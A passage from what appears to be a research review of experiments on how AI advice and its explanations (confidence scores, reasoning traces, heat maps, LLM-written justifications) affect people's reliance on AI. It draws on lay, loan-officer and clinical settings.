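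One suggested explanation is that people value advice more when they have chosen to receive it. Another is that people ask for help when they are unsure, which makes them more likely to accept an answer. Under the policy, people who had already made up their minds also saw the prediction. The comparison uses the same emails for both groups, but the people in them were not equally unsure when they saw the prediction.

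The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean worse judgment, either. With emails, people who had not asked for support followed correct predictions less often, but they also seemed to accept fewer wrong ones. Only 75 of the 1,227 observations involved a wrong prediction, which is too few to test this. The studies therefore can't show how selective disclosure affects overreliance.

It is also unclear whether the policy did better on photographs because it chose better cases or because it showed support more often. Participants who could request support had a reason to hold back, because they knew that a tie for a bonus would go to the person with fewer requests. The researchers wanted to compare the two systems as a whole, so they left out a group that received support on random items. Without such a group, the studies can't show that the threshold rule itself caused the gain.

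For someone designing focused explanations, the main limitation is that the support in these studies was a prediction or a set of likely answers, without reasons. The policy decided only whether to show all of it or none, so the studies test when to inform people, not which reasons to give them. In principle, a bank could use the same calculation to choose between showing two bars and four bars for each file, but it would need data on officers' decisions with each display. Giacchetta and colleagues leave the question of what to show to future research.

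### Adjusting explanations to trust

The threshold rule treats everyone as an average person, but the same officer may trust the AI too little one day and too much a few days later. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested explanations that depend on how much a person trusts the AI at that moment. Their participants were lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing simulated patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and confidence score, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

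Doctors' trust in the AI in one case was a good predictor of how they treated its advice in the next. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

The researchers therefore gave people a supporting explanation, three or four sentences in favour of the AI's answer, when their trust was below 5. When trust was above 8, people saw a counter-explanation instead, with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. They first tested each kind separately, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors per group, and counted only cases where the person's first answer and the AI's differed:

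| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | Right advice rejected: down 13–31% | Wrong advice accepted: down 10–23% |
| Both error rates added together | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Final accuracy | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The ranges cover three settings: doctors, lay people with a well-calibrated AI, and lay people with an overconfident one. The middle row is the most informative. The two error rates add up to 100% minus the gap between the share of right advice people followed and the share of wrong advice they followed, so a fall in the sum means that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. The sum would have stayed the same if the explanations had only made people more or less likely to follow both kinds of advice by the same amount.

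Showing the same kind of explanation in every case worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy, and always showing counter-explanations made lay people with high trust in the overconfident AI do worse than those who saw no explanation. Showing supporting explanations only when trust was low and counter-explanations only when it was high, in the same session, worked better overall than using either kind alone.

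The explanations may not account for all of the benefit, because people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tested delays separately with lay people. When trust was high, a ten-second pause after the advice reduced overreliance without any explanation. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help, but the message came before the advice, so this result doesn't show what a pause after the advice would do.

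Comparing only low-trust or only high-trust cases is also a problem, because an explanation can change trust and therefore which later cases count as low-trust. If supporting explanations raise the trust of the people who are easiest to persuade, those people leave the low-trust group, and those who remain are no longer comparable with the low-trust cases in the other condition.

This system would be hard to use with loan officers, because participants learned the right answer after every case, whereas an officer waits months or years to see whether a borrower repays. The bank would also have to ask officers about their trust repeatedly, because the researchers could not infer trust reliably from the record of earlier cases. The best of their five methods had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust ratings. Asking seems harmless, since people who were not asked about their trust behaved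 almost the same.

High trust is justified when the AI is much more accurate than the officer, and the officer then needs no warning. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual ability instead of using fixed cut-offs.

### Time, annoyance and rejected good advice

For an officer who reviews 40 files a day, a 30-second wait on each would add 20 minutes. Selective disclosure saves reading time, but the bank must first collect decisions made with and without advice. For the emails, those decisions came from an earlier study with 300 participants. Trust-adaptive explanations delay people only when their trust is at either end of the scale, but they add a question to every case.

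Evidence on annoyance is limited because most ratings come from single sessions with paid volunteers. People may find a question about their assumptions useful on the first plan but click through it without thinking by the hundredth. People who asked for advice may have followed it so readily because they chose when to be interrupted, but on photographs they were worse than the policy at choosing when to ask.

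Forcing can lead people to reject right advice, and this drawback is the easiest to overlook. In the earlier loan example, officers without an explanation reject right advice 12 times and accept wrong advice 10 times in every 100 decisions. If forcing lowered the shares of right and wrong advice they follow by as much as it did in the meal task, they would accept wrong advice about 3 fewer times and reject right advice 4 more times. De Jong and colleagues' partial explanations, another form of forcing, could also lead people to reject more right advice.

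Under selective disclosure, correct advice can go unused because the policy withholds it or because people ignore it when they didn't ask for it. Showing supporting explanations when trust was low reduced rejections of correct advice, but the message that the AI was thinking, which had the same aim, did not. A bank that worries most about bad loans may still prefer the forced pause, since officers would accept 7 errors instead of 10, though they would also turn down some applicants whom the AI had correctly recommended.

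## Explanations written by language models

A bank could also have a language model explain a refusal in a few sentences. SHAP calculates the bar for missed payments from the output of the bank's model, so the bar at least describes that model. A language model writes reasons for believing an answer, and those reasons may have played no part in producing it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) defines explanations in this way. For each of 12 factual questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, and they got a paragraph of supporting reasons both times. A bank could probably get a plausible case for refusing a loan and another for granting it from the same file.

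Some newer models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, warn against reading it as one, citing evidence that traces can misrepresent the computation behind an answer. They also point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. An officer therefore can't count on a trace or its summary to reveal that a refusal depended on the branch where the applicant applied. Prose can still help if it contains facts the officer can check or an argument the officer can follow.

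### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong on their own, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each of their 308 participants answered eight questions with advice from a fictional assistant, which was wrong half the time. The advice came with an explanation, with three links to web pages, with both or with neither. The last two rows of the table show the accuracy formula applied to these results.

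| | Answer only | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong advice followed | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Team accuracy if the AI is 50% accurate | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| Team accuracy if the AI is 80% accurate | 58% | 66% | 65% | 69% |

Averaged over the displays with and without links, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70% to 79%, and overreliance from 73% to 80%. These increases were mostly deference, as with explanation A in the loan example. Without links, participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers equally, at 5.5 out of 7. Explanations more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question.

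With links, people followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, and the difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002). Yet they opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When answers came without explanations, links reduced overreliance by ten points. If that fall came entirely from people who clicked, more than a third of them must have rejected a wrong answer they would otherwise have accepted. This is plausible because the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate even when the assistant was wrong. Poorer sources would presumably help less, and several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

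When the AI's advice was wrong, adding an explanation to the links raised overreliance from 68% to 77%, undoing most of the links' benefit. A bank that wants its officers to catch errors might therefore do better to link to the payment record without the paragraph of reasons. If it cares only about accuracy and its AI is usually right, it might do better to include both.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002). The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. If the effect is real, shortening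 an explanation could make a wrong answer harder to detect. For example, an editor who kept the claim about Brazil but cut the two population figures would remove the evidence against it.

### Persuasive wording

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the tone of the explanation. Their 320 participants judged either whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a course, and learned after each case whether they had been right. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and some also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length, so any differences in results between the styles are unlikely to come from the amount of text.

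The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but found no significant differences (p = 0.44). Neutral explanations did significantly increase reliance compared with the prediction alone, and the increase from mildly persuasive ones was close to significant (p < 0.09). The increase was smaller with extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. A bank therefore can't prevent extra reliance just by keeping the tone neutral.

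GPT-4o was right on only about 70% of the cases, so if people followed both its right and its wrong advice five percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by just two points. With 80 people per style and 20 decisions each, the experiment could easily have missed a change of that size.

Exploratory results suggest that people who saw explanations became worse at telling right advice from wrong. Those who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In the groups with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. Between 22% and 24% of people who saw persuasive explanations outperformed the AI, compared with 30% of those who saw only the prediction, but this difference was not significant.

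People also took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive texts, even though the researchers started the clock only once the whole explanation had appeared. Response times varied widely from person to person, and the extra time did not improve decisions. Marusich and colleagues compared their texts with the output of newer models and expect similar results, but they did not test those on people.

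### Separating the advice from its explanation

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's advice from that of its explanation by showing the advice first. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a written rationale or a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the AI.

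| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The advice improved people's answers, and the explanation only made them more confident. People who had already answered twice may have been reluctant to change their minds again, so the researchers ran a second study in which separate groups, 100 people in all, got different kinds of help with similar puzzles. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. People scored 25% alone and between 54% and 61% with the AI's answer. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference. When the AI was wrong, people with written explanations found the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 38% for people who saw the probabilities, but the differences among the four groups with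 AI help fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

On questions from the LSAT, written explanations did much better. The third study had 80 participants, and the AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on six questions out of ten:

| | Right advice followed | Right answer found when the advice was wrong | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Advice with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
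| Advice with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Advice with ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People given ChatGPT-5's explanations followed far more of the AI's correct advice and also recovered from more of its errors, so they weren't simply deferring to it. They were the only group that scored above the AI's own 60%. The experts' explanations were the short ones that Bansal and colleagues had used without success.

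The result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. Each group had 20 people judging the same ten questions, and only four of those questions provide evidence on wrong advice. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery from errors, so one is probably a copying mistake. The probabilities were also a weak baseline, because ChatGPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

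Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems. A reader can check each step of an argument against the text of an LSAT question, but has to translate sentences about a visual pattern back into shapes. This fits the idea that explanations help when people can verify the answer. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the LSAT questions, so the LSAT explanations may simply have been better.

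### Long explanations, short ones and full reasoning

Researchers find it hard to change only the length of an explanation, because a longer text usually contains more reasons. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) told three older models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, to explain an answer either with no length limit or in as few words as possible. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had 24 to 34. A third version gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

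The 179 participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. They were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw no reasons. But the longer texts did not help them tell right answers from wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have rated the right one higher about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons. Guessing would give 50%. In an earlier round of the study, the models' internal probabilities would have been higher for the right answer at least 75% of the time.

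The opening wording mattered more. People were much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people were better at judging which answers were right, but their own answers were no more accurate.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, came closer to testing length alone. Their 752 participants acted as hiring managers and received advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw three arguments for its recommendation, another saw only the first, and a third saw none. The short version therefore kept the long one's wording for the first argument, but it also left out the other two arguments.

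In the second half of the experiment, participants knew how well each candidate's personality fitted the job. They also knew that the AI lacked this information.

| | No reasoning | One line of reasoning | Three lines of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI before people had the extra information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement once they had it | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having it | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

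One line of reasoning raised agreement about as much as three lines did, so shortening the explanation did not remove its influence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to make less use of what only they knew. This would matter a great deal to a bank whose officers meet applicants in person. But part of the smaller gain arose because the groups shown reasoning had less room to improve. Reasoning had already slightly improved their decisions in the first half, when the AI's judgments were better than theirs.

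Palod and colleagues compared a full reasoning trace with a summary of it. High-school graduates judged whether an AI's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems were correct. The researchers chose problems that the participants could probably follow but not solve, and half of the answers were wrong. The AI was DeepSeek R1, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries. Two more groups saw an explanation that another model wrote afterwards, which argued either only for the answer or both for and against it. The rates for wrong answers are calculated from the accuracies and the rates for right answers that the paper reports. The last column gives the result of the accuracy formula for a better AI.

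| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if the AI is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% | 70% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% | 61% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% | 65% |

People who saw the summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than people who saw the full trace, but their acceptance rate for right answers was also 11 points lower. The summary may have left out the steps that made a right answer convincing. With 25 people per group and eight problems each, chance could also account for the difference. The comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because a summary changes the wording and content too.

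The layout of the reasoning may also matter. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 students looked for mistakes that the researchers had inserted into reasoning written by GPT-5. The reasoning for the same problems appeared in six formats, including a plain sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of smaller problems solved in order.

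| | Preferred by | Inserted mistake located | False alarm on sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Smaller problems in order | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The most popular format was one of the worst for finding mistakes. Each student judged each format only once in this task, either with or without a mistake, so the difference in false alarms may be due to about three people. The gap in locating mistakes between plain steps and the plan is much larger. Lim and colleagues caution that the formats also differed in length and detail. The students also knew they were looking for mistakes, while an officer with 40 files to clear may not be looking for any.

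Highlighting the parts that matter can also focus a written explanation without shortening it. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites an earlier finding that highlighted reasoning can help people recognise right answers but can also make wrong ones persuasive.

### Arguments for and against an answer

A one-sided text may persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Adding the arguments on the other side might reduce this overreliance, but the estimate from the experiment by Palod and colleagues is too imprecise to establish that it does. People who saw both sides accepted 47% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, while those who saw only arguments in favour accepted 58%. Even if all the answers were independent, the true effect of adding the second side could be anything from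 a 26-point fall to a 3-point rise.

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that only the two-sided explanations improved people's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong. People who saw the full trace were just as accurate as those who saw two-sided explanations, and both groups had the same 21-point gap between the share of right answers they accepted and the share of wrong ones. The groups differed in how readily they accepted answers, whether right or wrong.

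The researchers also say that one-sided explanations and traces increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47%, and lowest among people who saw both sides, at 41%. It falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones, so it is a poor measure of overreliance.

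The experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason makes it more believable that opposing arguments help, at least for people whose trust is high. The figures from Palod and colleagues suggest why showing such arguments to everyone works less well. People accepted fewer right answers with two-sided explanations than with the full trace or one-sided explanations. This matters little when half of the AI's answers are wrong. But with an AI that is 80% accurate, people would get 65% right with two-sided explanations, 68% with one-sided ones and 70% with the full trace, compared with 80% if they accepted every answer.

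A two-sided text about the loan refusal would mention the applicant's savings as well as the missed payments and the debt. It might also say that the missed payments could belong to another customer. An officer can check that possibility, but the participants in this experiment had no way to check the physics.

### What convinces people and what signals a right answer

Persuasive explanations would help people if the features that convinced them were also signs of a right answer. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, looked for such features in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Teams agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. They were right 43% of the time before seeing the suggestions and 82% afterwards. Picking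 one of the two AIs at random would have given the right answer 59% of the time.

The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose its answer. A language model scored the features that require judgment, such as coherence. The best predictors of a right answer included whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% of cases predicted correctly) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%). The best predictors of the team's choice were more superficial, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%), how similar its meaning was to that of the question (66%) and how many words the two shared (63%).

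Whether the explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question was the only feature in the top six on both lists. Players gave up wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited the question's clues. In one round, a team that had agreed with one AI's wrong answer switched to the other AI's right answer because the players trusted its citation more, even though the second AI was less confident.

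These are correlations, and explanations may not have driven most of the choices. Gor and colleagues coded the teams' recorded discussions and found that when teams revised an answer, they followed agreement between the AIs 55% of the time and an explanation only 4% of the time. Easy questions may also produce both right answers and well-grounded explanations. With 57 features, about three would pass the researchers' significance test by chance even if none mattered. The advice to cite evidence is still sensible, because an officer can look up "two missed payments in March" but not "a poor credit history".

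Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, skipped the search for good features and trained a model directly on how people decide. Their participants judged whether short posts came from a person or an AI. Instead of a verdict, the interface gave a few cues, each beginning with "Look for", such as evenly balanced emotional contrasts. The researchers built the system in three steps:

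1. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people who had seen a post with such cues.
2. They trained a small model to predict from a post and its cues how likely people were to decide correctly.
3. They used that prediction as the reward in training a language model, Qwen 3.6, to write new cues, with a small penalty for length.

In a randomised experiment with 1,277 new participants, people were right 63.8% of the time with the trained cues and 50.2% with the post alone. Accuracy was 51.2% with cues from the same model without this training. Training the model on people's preferences among explanations did little better, and training it on simulated decisions instead of human ones gave 55.2%. When the researchers repeated the procedure with political speeches, people identified the speaker's party 61.7% of the time with trained cues and 50.7% without any.

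This is one of the clearest gains from choosing an explanation's content by its effect on decisions, but it does not show that people judged the evidence better. Under the trained model, 81% of the explanations for AI-written posts pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% under the other methods. Readers could often guess the verdict from the cues, so some of the gain may come from following that implied verdict. No group was told the verdict outright, and telling them might have helped more. A language model simulating a participant got 76% right even with cues from the untrained model.

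The averages also don't show how the cues affected accuracy when they pointed to the wrong answer. To find out, Shu and colleagues would have to compare people's accuracy on those posts with and without the cues. A bank that trained explanations on its officers' decisions would need the same comparison.

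## Experiments with doctors and other professionals

In most of these experiments, paid online participants made decisions they had no training for. Professionals might use the same explanations better, because they can compare the AI's reasons with their own knowledge. So far, professionals have often deferred to the AI less than lay people, but explanations have seldom helped them catch its errors.

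The basic comparison gives much the same result as it did with online participants. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies on medical images, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in sequence, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

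Confidence scores, which were hard to improve on in the review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, can mislead professionals. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) gave 28 healthcare professionals varying amounts of explanation for decisions about breast cancer. High confidence scores raised their trust in the AI but also led them to overrely on it, which lowered their accuracy.

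### Biased advice on hospital patients

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

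All participants first judged two cases without AI, and their average accuracy was 73.0%. They then judged three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had most influenced the prediction.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
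| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it, and heat maps did not significantly reduce that harm. They recovered about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost. The 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heat maps might undo more than half of the loss, but not all of it.

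The heat maps contained evidence of the models' bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted bones instead of lungs. Another treated excess weight as a sign of heart failure, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that its heat maps highlighted body fat. A relevance filter might hide such clues, but the clinicians here could see them and mostly did not benefit.

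One reason may be that a heat map shows which parts of the image the model used, but not why. A bright patch on the spine does not obviously show that the model is using the patient's age. A bar labelled "age" would show this directly, but the experiment did not test one. The model also gave standard predictions for the other two diagnoses, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, so most of its output would have looked normal.

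If clinicians can't recognise wrong predictions, a system could try to withhold them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians, also on acute respiratory failure. The clinicians chose the right treatment about 62% of the time without AI and less often when they saw wrong predictions. When the system withheld those predictions, they chose correctly 55% of the time, so withholding them recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

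Clinicians also left more patients who needed treatment untreated when the system withheld its predictions. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as a loan officer might assume that a factor missing from the display doesn't matter. Undertreatment did not increase among clinicians who had used AI before.

### Boxes on chest X-rays

The nearest clinical test of a focused explanation is a randomised experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024), which compared explanations that point to a place on a chest X-ray with more general ones. The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each diagnosed eight X-rays with simulated advice, which was right on six and wrong on two. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence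 that the format of an explanation matters.

Half of the physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's.

| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |
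| Time spent on wrong advice | 20 seconds | 24 seconds |

Boxes clearly helped physicians use correct advice, but there is no sign that boxes helped them reject wrong advice. Even if all the decisions were independent, the true effect when the advice was wrong could be anything from an 11-point loss to a 6-point gain. Physicians with boxes also agreed with the AI more quickly, whether it was right or wrong, a pattern the researchers call reliance without verification.

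About half of the benefit came from two of the eight X-rays. With boxes, 97% of physicians confirmed a hiatus hernia, compared with 80% with typical examples. For a rib fracture, the figures were 64% and 46%. Without these two cases, the gap on correct advice falls from 7.5 to 3.7 points. A small fracture is hard to find but fairly easy to confirm once someone points to it, so the result fits the argument that explanations help when people can verify them.

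Whether boxes or examples worked better depended on the doctors' expertise and the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the AI was highly confident, and radiologists did so only if it was not. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence persuaded the non-radiologists, while radiologists were sceptical of typical examples when confidence was low. But the boxes were also tighter when confidence was high, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tighter boxes from the effect of higher stated confidence. The main results for wrong advice are not broken down by expertise. Radiologists did rate right advice as much more useful than wrong advice, and the other doctors' ratings differed less.

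The experiment does not show whether focusing an explanation improves it. A box and a comparison picture are different kinds of explanation, and no participant saw the same X-ray with every influential area marked, with a random area marked, or with no explanation. Expert radiologists also drew the boxes, whereas an actual model might highlight a different area, such as the spine.

### Tutors who override good advice

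Professional training can make people more sceptical of AI advice without making them better at the task. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online participants. Both groups judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising effort instead of ability. GPT-4's advice was right 80% of the time. Some displays also gave written reasons, and some highlighted the words that met the standard for good praise, which is close to a focused explanation.

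| | Tutors: right advice followed | Tutors: wrong advice followed | Tutors: accuracy | Others: right advice followed | Others: wrong advice followed | Others: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 70% | – | – | 71% |
| Advice only | 79% | 66% | 70% | 87% | 76% | 74% |
| Highlighted words | 80% | 65% | 71% | 90% | 79% | 76% |
| Written reasons | 84% | 75% | 73% | 89% | 80% | 75% |
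| Both | 84% | 72% | 73% | 92% | 84% | 77% |

Tutors rejected more of the AI's errors than the online participants did, but they also rejected more of its correct advice, so they did worse overall. With advice alone, the tutors would do better than the online participants only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time.

Highlighting had no significant effect on how often people followed either kind of advice. Written reasons led people to follow both kinds more often, which is another case of deference. Neither type of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both nearly doubled the time people took, from about 6 seconds per case to 11 or 12.

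Without AI, the tutors did no better than the online participants, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts who are better at the task. It shows how people who think of themselves as trained respond to advice. The tutors were also much younger, averaging 22 years old compared with 39. The researchers made sure that the AI was right on the first five cases in each condition, which may have raised everyone's trust in it.

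### Lay people and physicians on skin disease

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing real expertise. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without an AI that was right on 10 of every 12 photographs. The table shows how many points their accuracy changed when they saw the AI's output.

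| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With reasons written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanations are in the same order in both columns, so the more an explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians typed in their own diagnoses of a wider range of skin diseases. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points when the advice came with a confidence score and by 17.7 points when it came with written reasons, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors.

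This conclusion is too strong because, without AI, the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much. A doctor who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis has overrelied on it, but the doctor's accuracy stays the same. To measure resistance to wrong advice, the researchers would have to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong answer.

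The researchers compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task and found that more of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were never right when the AI was wrong. But anyone who can't diagnose these diseases will meet that definition, even if they ignore the AI, so the students may just have known less.

Written reasons did have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08). A doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask for a second opinion, though the experiment did not allow this.

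### One diagnosis or five

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the recent clinical experiment most relevant to how much an explanation should cover. The researchers randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a 2023 model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. The first kind of output gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, the second listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third gave a step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis. The second and third kinds were each about 200 words long.

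Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, 9.7 points more than those who saw the list and 7.2 points more than those who saw a bare diagnosis. The researchers generated each format separately, and GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases with step-by-step reasoning, 75% with the bare diagnosis and 65% with the first diagnosis on the list. The results seem to favour explaining one answer in depth, but part of the advantage may come from GPT-4's higher accuracy in that format.

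The order of the formats changed on the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with the argument and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, and the step-by-step format had no significant effect. The argument still came out ahead in another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But that adjustment can't fully correct for GPT-4 making its mistakes on different patients in each format.

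The same problem affects the figures on wrong advice. Radiologists followed the list's first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with about 30% for the argument. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. This is plausible, but the list was wrong on seven patients and the argument on only four, and the list's extra errors may have been harder to spot. A fair test would keep each patient's diagnosis the same and vary only the explanation.

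In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), clinicians accepted advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP or no explanation. Higher acceptance alone doesn't show that their judgment improved.

### Private information, prior views and time

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* finds that a machine-learning model is much better than loan officers at using the figures in a file. The officers can take in only a few of the figures, and they focus on striking ones, such as a large jump in cash flow. But they treat those figures as red flags and use them to decide where to ask further questions, which gives them information the model lacks.

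Most of the experiments could not test whether an explanation prompts people to look in this way for information the AI lacks. A radiologist reading a written case can't call anyone to ask for more information, and the physicians in Xu and colleagues' study could not examine the patients and did not even know their ages.

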